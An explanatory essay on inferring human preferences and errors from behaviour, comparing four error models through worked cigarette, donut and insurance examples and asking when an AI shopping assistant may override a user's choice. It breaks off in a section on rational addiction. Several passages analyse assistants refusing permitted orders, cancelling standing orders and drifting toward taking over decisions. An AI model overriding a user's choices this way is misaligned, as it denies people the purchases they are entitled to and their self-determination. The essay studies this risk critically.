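# Smoking, procrastination, undersaving and sunk costs: what four models of human error infer, and when an assistant should override the choice

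## Why the same choice can be read as a preference or as a mistake

Suppose a person tells their AI shopping assistant that they want to quit smoking, and later tells it to reorder cigarettes. One reasonable observer thinks the order shows what the person wants, because they know the risks, enjoy smoking, and don't mean what they say about quitting. Another thinks the order is a lapse and the wish to quit is the better guide. A choice is contested when reasonable observers disagree about it in this way. To handle a contested choice, the assistant needs an error model, which is an account of how a person's choices depart from what they want.

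Many smokers are like the user in this example. According to *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a report from the CDC, the US public health agency, 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. About 68% of them wanted to quit and 53% tried, but fewer than 9% succeeded. Anyone who looked only at their purchases would conclude that they were content to go on smoking. But by 2021, about two thirds of the adults who had ever smoked had quit, according to CDC figures, so for many people the wish to quit was sincere.

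### Reading wants off behavior

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. Most economists never went that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). They kept the method of recording choices, finding a utility function (a numerical score over options) that those choices maximize, and using it to predict choices in other situations.

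We can infer a preference from a choice only if we know what the chooser believed. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. This choice does not show that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful. Even Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants that the theory's adherents must accept "a limited mentalism".

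Mistakes, like false beliefs, can make a person's choices a poor guide to what they want. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two coincide when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They probably differ when a worker puts all their retirement savings into their employer's stock, because workers surveyed about this stock wrongly rate it, on average, as safer than a diversified fund.

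In computer science, the corresponding method is inverse reinforcement learning. An algorithm takes a record of behavior and returns a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that would explain the record. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes the usual procedure, which is to model how wants lead to choices and then use the model to infer wants from observed choices. The model normally assumes that people choose optimally apart from random noise. The paper gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's behavior very well and still fail to identify what they value.

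### Two people who behave identically

Even when a person makes no mistakes, their rewards are generally not identified, meaning that the available data fit more than one set of values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that adding a suitable bonus for reaching a situation and subtracting it on leaving doesn't change the best course of action, so even rich data on the person's choices can't distinguish the two versions. This ambiguity is tolerable because an assistant that maximized either version in the same surroundings would do the same things.

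Preferences are much harder to infer from choices when people make errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill and biases. Together they produce the policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Its first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs π for every reward function.

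Two people with opposite preferences can make the same choice if they plan differently. Suppose each can reorder cigarettes or let them run out. A competent planner, who takes whichever option they value more, will reorder if they value reordering at 1 and running out at −1. A perfectly perverse planner, who takes whichever option they value less, will also reorder if those values are swapped.

Observing more choices does not help tell the two people apart. Suppose a pregnant relative comes to stay. The first person's values switch to −1 for A and 1 for B, so they let the cigarettes run out. The perverse planner's values switch the other way, and they also let the cigarettes run out. The two make the same choice in every new situation because the planner's reversed values and reversed rule cancel out. Yet when the relative is not staying, an assistant would serve the first person best by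 ordering the cigarettes and the perverse planner best by not ordering them.

The assistant can't avoid the problem by hedging either. Regret is the gap between the best result available to the person and the one the assistant brings about. In the example, an assistant that always supplies A has a regret of 2, the maximum, if the person wants B. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whether the person wants A or B, and no other policy guarantees less. More generally, whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with the person's behavior gives it at least half of the maximum regret, a theorem Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work.

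### Why the simpler explanation does not settle it

Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the perverse planner, absurd as it is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the perverse pair is hardly longer than the one for the competent pair, since it needs only a minus sign on the planner and another on the reward. Other useless explanations are also short. One gives the person no wants and a planner that simply does whatever the person does. Another gives them a single want, to do exactly what they do, which they satisfy perfectly.

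A sensible explanation needs much more detail, including which biases the person has and how strong each one is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need thousands of such facts, and a judgment about which of them count as errors.

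This second half of the argument is weaker than the first, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. The shortest program for a person's behavior may include something like their real wants and biases, since a brain with wants and biases produced the behavior. The useless explanations, which take the behavior as given and add to it, would then be slightly longer, but that would do little to rule them out. Under the usual simplicity weighting, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs add two bits, the perverse reading is still a quarter as probable as the competent one, which is a poor margin for deciding whether someone wants their cigarettes.

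People often agree about what someone wants and whether that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. They conclude that someone has to supply these assumptions, not that telling preferences from mistakes is hopeless.

Economists have reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) show that even unlimited data on a perfectly rational person's choices cannot establish which situations make that person better off. They imagine someone who would live happily on a "non-smoking farm" but would feel miserable about having decided to move there. This person never moves, so their choices look the same as those of someone who would hate living there.

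Adding an assumption can make the same sort of data informative. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) describes a woman who bets on coin flips. After three heads in a row, she prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The bet she turns down is worth more on a fair coin ($105 on average against $102.50), and she chooses it when she has seen no flips. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, her choices show that she mistakenly believes tails is more likely after a run of heads. Without that assumption, we could equally say that she enjoys betting on tails after such a run.

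A wrong assumption about a person's bias can do more harm than no assumption. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student misjudged how long the work would take. An assistant that attributed the late nights to a craving for immediate reward might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

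Despite the theorem about arbitrary planners, data can count against an error model when the candidate models are few and each is narrowly defined. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver with limited attention, then tries to explain the driving as that of a fully attentive driver with unusual preferences. In one simple scene, no setting of the extra rewards, the noise and the discount rate reproduced the behavior.

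### Four error models

Four models cover most of the accounts of human error that economists, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed. In the Boltzmann model, choices are noisy, and people choose an option more often the more they value it. In the present-biased model, people give extra weight to what happens now, so they accept a cigarette tonight even though they would have declined one planned for next month. In the resource-rational model, people do as well as they can, given that thinking, remembering and self-control take effort. In the reflective-endorsement model, a choice is an error if the person would reject it after informed and careful thought.

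The last of these relies on the person's own judgment, and there is some evidence that people do judge their own choices to be mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to obey, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. Inconsistency alone would not have proved a mistake, because people sometimes stand by it, a point central to Ferreira's *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

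A year of cigarette orders means something different under each model. Under the Boltzmann model, it is strong evidence that the person values smoking. Under the present-biased model, the same orders are compatible with a person who, looking ahead, would rather not smoke at all. A resource-rational smoker may want to quit and still be right that quitting would take too much effort this month. Under the reflective-endorsement model, the orders alone are weak evidence, and the conclusion depends mostly on whether the wish to quit would survive careful thought.

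Daily smoking, putting off a task, saving too little for retirement and continuing a failing project can each be read as a preference or as a mistake, which makes them good tests of the models. They are also common, and researchers have measured them for decades. About 1.2 billion people used tobacco in 2024, according to PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025). Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement plan. After six months, between 25% and 43% of new employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. The two sets of figures probably can't both show what the employees wanted.

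Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that a choice may not match a person's interests: the person chose passively, the problem was complex, they had little experience of it, someone was marketing to them, or the costs and benefits fell at different times. Retirement saving can show all five, while smoking and procrastination show at least the last. Continuing the failing project fits the list least well, since the project's owner may know the field and choose deliberately. Observers are suspicious of that choice because it seems to be influenced by a sunk cost, which is money or effort that nobody can recover.

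### What an assistant can do

Between placing the order and thwarting it, an assistant has several options.

| Response | What the assistant does with the cigarette order |
|---|---|
| Comply | Places it |
| Inform | Places it, and mentions the user's wish to quit or some relevant fact |
| Ask | Holds it until the user confirms |
| Delay | Places it after a wait, say a day, unless the user cancels |
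| Enforce an earlier limit | Declines whatever exceeds a cap that the user set last month |
| Refuse | Declines it, although the user set no cap |
| Act against the choice | Cancels a standing order, or buys nicotine patches instead |

The last three are overrides, meaning that the assistant refuses to carry out a choice the person is making now, or works against it. Enforcing an earlier limit differs from the other two because the user authorized it. The cap is a commitment device, a way for people to restrict or penalize their own later choices. The assistant still has to decide which of the user's own choices better represents what they want, the limit they set last month or the choice they are making tonight.

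An assistant that only maximized its estimate of what the user wants would drift toward the bottom of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann explain why in an appendix. A person who plans imperfectly gets less than the best available result when left alone, so an assistant sure of the person's reward function always gains by taking over the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their formalism leaves out self-determination, which many people would want to protect here. The assistant would also be just as ready to take over if it had the reward function wrong. If the user does want to smoke, an assistant convinced of the opposite will cancel the standing order and count that as help.

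## Stating the four models so that they can be applied

Before an assistant can apply any of the four error models, someone has to state the model's rule exactly and supply the quantities that can't be inferred from choices alone.

| Model | What the observer must supply | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | The consistency parameter α | A random slip toward an option the person values less |
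| Present-biased | The strength of the bias, the ordinary discount rate, and whether the person foresees the bias | Taking an option with a lower long-run value because it pays off now |
| Resource-rational | The strategies open to the person and the mental cost of each | Using a worse strategy than the person could have managed, after counting its cost |
| Reflective-endorsement | What the person would conclude after informed and careful thought | Any choice the person would then disown |

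### Boltzmann choice

In the Boltzmann model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(α × value), where exp is the exponential function. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. For two options, A and B, the rule becomes:

ln (probability of A ÷ probability of B) = α × (value of A − value of B)

An observer who knows α can use this to turn a frequency into a difference in value. Someone who has tea rather than coffee on 90% of mornings chooses tea at odds of 9 to 1. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, tea is worth 2.2 units more to them than coffee if α = 1, but only 1.1 more if α = 2. The choices determine only the product of α and the difference, so the strength of the inferred preference depends on the α the observer assumes. The choices also don't determine the level of the two values. Adding 100 to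 both leaves every probability unchanged, so the observer can't tell whether the person would rather have had neither drink.

In this model, the worse an option is, the less often a person picks it. At α = 1, a person picks an option that is worse by 1 unit about 27% of the time, and one that is worse by 5 units less than 1% of the time. This seems right for many small decisions.

The model can't represent an error that always points the same way. Whenever α is above zero, the better of two options gets more than half of the choices, so the option a person chooses more often must be the one they value more. Suppose some bias leads a person to take the worse option 70% of the time. The observer computes ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in favor of the worse option, and more data only makes the observer more certain. Changing α can shrink the figure but can't reverse its sign. Shah and colleagues raise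 the same difficulty with their example of the graduate student who missed the deadline. Random noise makes underestimating a task as likely as overestimating it, so an observer who assumes such noise can't tell whether the student meant to finish earlier or even later.

The usual argument for the Boltzmann model is that it is simple, needing only one number, and that a single inconsistent choice doesn't refute it. Developers also rely on it when they train AI assistants from human ratings, which a later section describes.

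A better argument is that noise carries information. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) compare what an observer can infer about two kinds of people who are still learning what they like. One kind is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best option shrinks toward zero. Such a person might settle on tea at once and never try anything else. The observer then can't distinguish someone who loves tea and dislikes every other drink from someone who likes all drinks equally, since both could have tea every day. In general, the observer can recover only the favorite. The other kind makes Boltzmann choices, using estimates of value that approach the truth over time. The observer can then work out how much the person values every option, provided that each one turns up at least once. An occasional coffee shows how close coffee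 comes to tea, which helps an assistant find a substitute when the tea runs out.

### Present bias

Most people care somewhat less about later rewards than about earlier ones. If a person multiplies the value of a reward by δ for each day of delay, their plans are consistent. This is because the weight on one day relative to the next is the same however far off the two days are. Present bias adds a second multiplier, β, which applies to everything except the present. The weights on today, tomorrow and the days after are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

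A person with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 is offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow. They value the $110 at $88, so they take the $100. If they are offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, they value the amounts at $80 and $88 and prefer to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. No value of δ alone could produce this reversal.

Evans and colleagues use a related formula, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d has weight 1/(1 + kd). A larger k means a stronger bias. With k = 1 and delays measured in days, $110 tomorrow is valued at $55, less than $100 today, but $110 in 31 days is valued at $3.44, more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. The hyperbolic formula spreads the extra drop in weight over time, while the quasi-hyperbolic formula puts all of it between now and the next period. Setting β to 1 in the quasi-hyperbolic formula gives an option's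 long-run value. The nearest equivalent in the hyperbolic formula is setting k to 0, which removes all discounting.

Behavior also depends on whether people foresee their own bias. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people looking for lunch on a grid of streets. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Beth, who has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the store. Alice is naive, which means she expects to weigh her options later as she does now. Beth is sophisticated and knows that she will give a donut its full weight once it is within reach.

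Some made-up numbers reproduce both routes. Let a donut give 10 units on arrival and −8 one step later, for a long-run value of 2. Let the cafe give 2 units on arrival and 9 one step later, for a long-run value of 11. With k = 1, the two meals look like this to Alice as she walks:

| Steps to the donut store | Steps to the cafe | Discounted value of a donut | Discounted value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
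| 4 | 7 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.90 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.33 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.33 | 1.90 |

Alice prefers the cafe until she is one step from the donut store. Beth knows her preference would switch there too, so she expects the short route to end in a donut, worth 0.67 to her at the start. She instead takes a nine-step detour to the cafe, which is worth 1.02. Foresight doesn't always help. If there were no detour and another donut store were three steps from the start, Beth would go straight there, because she would expect to end up with a donut anyway and the nearer one is worth 0.90.

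The best evidence for present bias is that people reverse their plans and pay to stop themselves from doing so. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives the example of someone who pays a personal trainer to force them out of bed for a 6 a.m. workout. A person who could follow through on yesterday's plan would have no reason to spend the money. The present-biased model explains both behaviors with one extra number. However, reversals have other possible causes, and noise in a person's view of the future can look like impatience.

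Choices can provide evidence about β, but they don't show that β is a mistake. Suppose someone closes the donut store on Alice's route. The value of her outcome rises from 0.67 to 1.25 as judged at the start of the walk, but falls from 2.33 to 1.90 as judged one step from the door. As Peysakhovich points out, under either discounting formula we can't say whether an intervention made a person better off without deciding which period's self to count. Economists usually count the long-run value, which is 11 for the cafe and 2 for a donut, but this adds an assumption about whose view has authority. One argument for it is that under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a person judging from any earlier date would rank the options by their long-run values, though the person at the door could reply that the earlier self wasn't hungry.

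Peysakhovich instead attributes the same reversals to an impulsive system and a deliberate system that jointly produce each choice, where overruling the impulsive one takes effort. Suppose a dieter is choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut has an impulsive score of 1 and a deliberate score of −1, while the kale has an impulsive score of 0 and a deliberate score of 1. Choosing kale takes ψ units of self-control for each point of impulsive score lost, and this effort is subtracted from the deliberate score. The donut's total is therefore −1 and the kale's is 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2.

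If the dieter orders today for tomorrow, the impulsive system might discount the day's delay by a factor of 0.6 and the deliberate system by 0.99. The dieter then chooses kale whenever ψ is at most 3.3, because a delayed donut is easier to resist. Anyone with ψ between 2 and 3.3 eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow. Peysakhovich's account has a single standard of welfare only because he assumes that the deliberate system's scores reflect what the person truly wants.

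### Resource rationality

If self-control takes effort, a person who eats the donut may be doing as well as they can. The resource-rational model extends this thought to thinking, attention and memory. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy for a person as the one that maximizes:

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

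The comparison covers only strategies that a human brain can carry out. The cost is an opportunity cost, meaning whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. Lieder and Griffiths also count the cost of overriding an automatic response, which is how the model accounts for self-control.

Suppose a tenant has to renew their home insurance. They can keep the old policy, check two rivals or compare all twelve on the market. The expected savings are $0, $40 and $70, and the effort is equivalent to losing $0, $10 and $60. The net gains are $0, $30 and $10, so the tenant should check two rivals, even though a full comparison would save another $30 on the policy. An observer who ignored the effort would conclude that the tenant was careless or didn't much want the money. Keeping the old policy would be an error under the resource-rational model, because it forgoes a net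 gain of $30.

Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have given people simple habits that mostly spare them from doing this calculation before each decision, which would itself take time and effort. These habits perform well on average, so one bad result doesn't show that a habit is bad.

The model is attractive because it explains behavior that otherwise looks foolish. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second without looking at the rest, because all of its payoffs fall between $5.50 and $9.75. If looking takes effort, stopping there can be the best strategy. Limited attention may also explain why some people don't spend less as their bank balance falls, although they could check it for free.

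The model also suggests ways to help people without overriding their choices. Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, studied a simulated farm that is hard to run because good decisions require planning many steps ahead. They modeled people as planning one step ahead and calculated which intermediate goal would help such a planner most. With that goal, their simulated planners' average score rose from 0.069 to 0.696. Giving human participants the same goal also improved their performance. An observer who assumed that people did poorly because they weren't interested in the farm would have missed this way to help them.

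The main objection to the resource-rational model is that it can justify any behavior if we assume a suitable cost. Suppose a person values a dental check-up at 50 and an evening at home at 5, and stays at home. If we say that going to the dentist takes 46 units of willpower, the check-up is worth only 4 and staying at home was the best choice. We can justify any other choice in the same way, by making the cost of the rejected option larger than its advantage. Such costs, like Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, fit any behavior and therefore don't explain it. The recommended procedure makes this abuse somewhat easier, because Lieder and Griffiths advise researchers whose model makes wrong predictions to refine their assumptions about the person's task and mental limits, and then try again.

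Costs need separate evidence. We could ask the tenant what they would pay someone else to check two insurance policies. If the answer is $10 and the tenant still skips a check that would save $40, the choice is an error under the model. If our only evidence that checking is costly is that the tenant didn't do it, we learn nothing new from the model.

Researchers can use the model to identify errors when they know what people give up by thinking longer. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which participants judge, for example, whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as possible. Here, thinking longer takes up time, so researchers can calculate the best moment to stop. Participants gathered too much evidence before answering. Someone could still defend their behavior as rational by saying that they hated being wrong, but would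 then have to measure how strong that dislike was.

Few contested choices have costs as clear as these. Dimov (2020), in *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis*, argues that psychologists have been slow to discover the mind's limits because even the simplest behavior involves most of the mind. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) offers a different defense, which is that models that attribute more rationality to people are easier to refute, so researchers do well to start with the most rational model and add limits only when they are needed to explain the data. This justifies a research method, but it doesn't justify an assistant in assuming that a particular user's choice was the best they could manage. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for building models, and say that they did not design it as "a new standard of normativity" for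 judging people.

### Reflective endorsement

The Boltzmann, present-biased and resource-rational models all predict behavior. The reflective-endorsement model only defines what counts as an error and doesn't predict how often people make one.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, give this standard a notation. D is the choice a person makes. D* is the choice they would make if they had all the information they could feasibly get at the time, understood the situation and thought it through. The error is ε = D − D*. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "reflective equilibrium" for moral views that rest on a person's considered judgment. D* doesn't require omniscience, so someone who carries an umbrella all day because the forecast predicted rain has made no error if the sky stays clear.

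Ludwig and colleagues use the notation to show what familiar policies assume. Leaving people to choose assumes that ε is zero or close to it. A nudge, which steers people in one direction but leaves them free to go the other way, assumes that ε has the same sign for everyone, or at least most people. A recommender system that offers people what similar people chose assumes that errors average out to zero once it accounts for the person's features, which is similar to what the Boltzmann model assumes.

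These assumptions can all fail at once. Suppose two people each go to the gym once a week. One of them, on reflection, would go three times, so ε = −2. The other has a relative in crisis and, on reflection, would skip the gym this week, so ε = 1. A recommender that learned from their behavior would suggest one visit to both, and a campaign for more exercise would help the first person and harm the second. The best argument for reflective endorsement is that it allows for both mistakes and differences in what people want.

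Judging people by what they did while confused can have serious consequences. Ludwig and colleagues describe a study of people summoned to court in New York City for low-level offenses, 47% of whom failed to appear. The courts threaten such people with arrest, as if they had decided to stay away. When researchers redesigned the summons so that the time and place were easy to find, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points. Those people probably would not have chosen to miss court if they had understood the form. It is less clear why the larger number who would still have missed court did so. Some may have had other obstacles, and others may have meant to stay away.

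D* is hard to observe. Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether a decision is stable by giving a small random sample of users more information or a different framing and seeing whether they change their minds. They call the test imperfect. A stubborn person will pass it without having thought about the decision, and an impressionable one may abandon a good decision because the new framing was persuasive.

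Armstrong counts something as a bias only if the person endorses, at some level, calling it one. For example, procrastination is a bias in someone who wishes they didn't do it, but not necessarily in someone who is content to work that way. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he starts from the preferences that fit a person's behavior, then corrects them using the person's preferences about their own decisions, such as not wanting to be swayed by prejudice or worry, or wanting to be consistent over time.

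The words "at some level" matter because people can also have preferences about which of their rules to follow. Many people would agree that adding a third option shouldn't change their choice between two others. Yet a guest may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy, and would have taken a different slice if the largest had not been on the plate. The guest has broken the rule but, on reflection, is happy about it. Armstrong gives priority to the higher-level preference here, although he admits he doesn't know how to weigh the levels in general.

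Ludwig and colleagues ask what people would endorse if they were informed, whereas Armstrong's proposal can also work with what they endorse already. The difference matters to an assistant because the two can conflict. Someone may be proud of never seeing a doctor, but would change their mind if they knew that a symptom of theirs was serious. Someone else may scold themselves for watching television every evening, but would conclude that they need the rest if they thought about it properly.

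We can learn what people endorse now by asking them, but we always have to predict what they would endorse if informed. Predictions about informed endorsement are easier to abuse, since a confident assistant can defend almost any interference by saying that the user would agree if they understood. Armstrong warns that asking is also risky, because an AI can influence what people endorse through the questions it chooses, and suggests relying on data that the AI could not have affected, such as the person's behavior over the previous year.

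To estimate D* from D, an assistant still needs a predictive model of the error. Ludwig and colleagues complain that most findings in behavioral economics give only the direction of an error. To correct for the gambler's fallacy in the woman who bet on tails after a run of heads, an algorithm would need an estimate of how much each additional head changes her belief.

### Inferring wants and errors together

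In 2016, Evans and colleagues showed how a program could infer a person's wants and errors at the same time. Each hypothesis about the person specifies how much they value each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how strongly they discount the future (k), how consistent their choices are (α), and whether they are naive, sophisticated or time-consistent. For each quantity, the program starts by treating all values within a limited range as equally likely. It then raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis according to how well that hypothesis predicts the route the person took.

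Alice's route makes little sense if she is a consistent planner. If she had wanted a donut, she could have gone to an identical store closer to where she started, and if she had wanted the cafe, she would have kept walking. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut store, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If Beth's route also leads toward a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

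In one case, the same person makes three trips, two to the donut store and one to the cafe by Beth's detour. Going by frequency alone, an observer using the Boltzmann model with α = 1 would conclude that donuts are worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than the cafe, and would have to treat the detour as noise. The program instead gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. Someone who goes out of their way to avoid a donut store is probably tempted by donuts, and temptation would also explain the two trips to the donut store. The probability rises above 0.59 if the program's prior gives less weight to very noisy choices. But 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds, and would be a weak basis for overriding the person's choice.

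Evans and colleagues then checked whether people reason the same way. In their first experiment, 120 participants were told that the person on the map knew the area, and were shown two earlier trips that suggested the person liked the cafe. They then rated several explanations for Alice's or Beth's route. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's route and to avoiding temptation for Beth's.

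In the second experiment, participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for a version of Alice's route and 40 for a version of Beth's. Temptation came up less often than simple preferences and false beliefs. One participant thought that Alice hadn't known about the nearer donut store, and another that she might like the second store's donuts better. The program's three highest-scoring explanations matched the participants' top three in each case. The program also ranked temptation lower, because temptation fits these routes only if the values of the two meals fall within a narrow range.

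In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three trips and were asked which restaurant the person preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the cafe, close to the program's 59%. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is good evidence that people don't simply count choices, which would have favored donuts by two to one, but weak evidence that most people infer a preference for the cafe. None of the experiments could show that the program or the participants were right, because the person on the map was a drawing and had no actual preferences. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

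Later work showed that an algorithm can infer the wrong preferences if it assumes the wrong error model. Peysakhovich simulated dieters with an impulsive and a deliberate system on a grid containing a donut and a kale smoothie. An algorithm that assumed rational planning concluded that the dieters liked donuts, because they ate one whenever they started close to it. An assistant that trusted this conclusion would have offered them more donuts. Algorithms that assumed the correct two-system model found that only the impulsive system liked donuts. But when the impulsive system was sophisticated about later choices and the algorithm assumed it was naive, the algorithm again drew the wrong conclusion.

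Shah and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could avoid such assumptions by learning the bias from data. They trained a neural network to plan as simulated people did. Some of these people were naive or sophisticated about temptation, and others were overconfident, too cautious or short-sighted. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers either told the network what the people wanted in some tasks or assumed that the people planned almost optimally. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was small compared with the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network. They concluded that algorithms would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

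All of this work assumes that people have a fixed way of choosing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues drop that assumption in their 2026 paper. Their example is a viewer who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. They also point out that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe a person with limited mental resources. A person who chose in exact proportion to exp(α × value) would have to know the value of every option perfectly and err only when choosing. They leave modelling learners with limited mental resources to future research. An assistant that applied the plain Boltzmann model to someone's first month in a new city would treat every visit to a disappointing restaurant as evidence that they liked it.

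## A daily smoker

Suppose a woman has about 20 occasions a day when she could light a cigarette, such as the end of a meal or a break at work. She has lit one on 90% of them for years. Her AI assistant orders her cigarettes, so it knows roughly how much she smokes, but it doesn't know why.

### The same cigarettes under four models

The immediate benefit of a cigarette is b, which includes the pleasure and the relief from craving. The delayed harm is c, which is mostly damage to her health. Going without is worth 0, and α is 1 throughout.

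Her odds of smoking are 9 to 1, the same as the tea drinker's odds of choosing tea, so an observer using the Boltzmann model concludes that a cigarette is worth 2.2 more to her than going without. Learning that smoking is more dangerous than expected would not change the observer's figure. If c turns out to be 10, the observer concludes that b is 12.2.

If she is present-biased, she counts only a fraction β of the delayed cost when she lights up. A field experiment described below found a β of 0.67 for American smokers. With that value, her behavior implies that b − 0.67c = 2.2, so the long-run value of a cigarette, b − c, is 2.2 − 0.33c.

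| Delayed cost (c) | Immediate benefit (b) | Long-run value (b − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.9 | −1.1 |
| 20 | 15.6 | −4.4 |

A woman in any row of this table would smoke on 90% of occasions. The long-run value of a cigarette is negative once c exceeds about 6.7, so even an observer who knows her β needs separate evidence about c to tell whether smoking is a mistake. If c is 10, each cigarette leaves her 1.1 worse off in the long run. If she then chose by long-run value, she would still smoke on about 25% of occasions, through random slips.

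The resource-rational model can fit the same behavior without present bias. Suppose she gives the future its full weight, a cigarette is worth −1.1 to her, and the effort of resisting one is worth −3.3. The difference is again 2.2, so she again smokes on 90% of occasions. She would prefer a life without cigarettes, but resisting one is worse for her than smoking it.

This defense of her smoking is weaker if resisting gets easier with time. If the effort stays at 3.3 for four weeks and then disappears, she is 2.2 worse off on each occasion during those weeks than if she had smoked, and 1.1 better off on each occasion afterwards. She would break even eight weeks after the effort ended and gain from then on. A smoker in this position who could manage the four weeks but never quits is making an error under the resource-rational model too.

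Under the reflective-endorsement model, two women who both smoke on 90% of occasions can get opposite verdicts. One has read about the risks, thought about them calmly, and concluded that she would rather never smoke again, so every cigarette she smokes is an error. The other is 75, knows the risks equally well, and enjoys smoking with two old friends. None of her cigarettes is an error, because she would choose the same again. Other smokers fall in between, such as one who would happily give up 16 of her 18 daily cigarettes but wants to keep the two after dinner.

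### The case for the rational smoker

The best-known defense of smokers comes from the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who proposed a theory of "rational addiction" in 1988. They thought a smoker could take into account that cigarettes are addictive and still choose to smoke.

Gruber and Kőszegi restate the theory in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001) before criticizing it. Past smoking builds up a stock, S, and a share d of the stock fades each month. If a person smokes an amount a this month, next month's stock is (1 − d)(S + a). A larger stock makes the person worse off, but it also makes the next cigarette more valuable compared with going without. The smoker foresees both effects and chooses how much to smoke, now and later, to get the most utility over time.

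The theory can explain much of what looks like weakness. A heavy smoker may be unhappy and still be choosing well, because the stock of past smoking that makes them unhappy also makes stopping unpleasant. Becker and Murphy also described how such a person might quit abruptly rather than cut down. Failed attempts to quit don't refute the theory either. Gruber and Kőszegi concede that a consistent planner might try quitting to find out how hard it is, or in the hope of finding an easy moment. A defender could add that only the smoker feels the pleasure and the craving, and that an assistant that sees only the orders is poorly placed to correct the smoker.

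The theory also makes the testable prediction that smokers should cut back now if they expect a price rise next year. Part of the value of a cigarette today is that it makes next year's cigarettes more enjoyable, so it is worth less to someone who expects to smoke less next year. A smoker who ignored the future would not react until the price went up.

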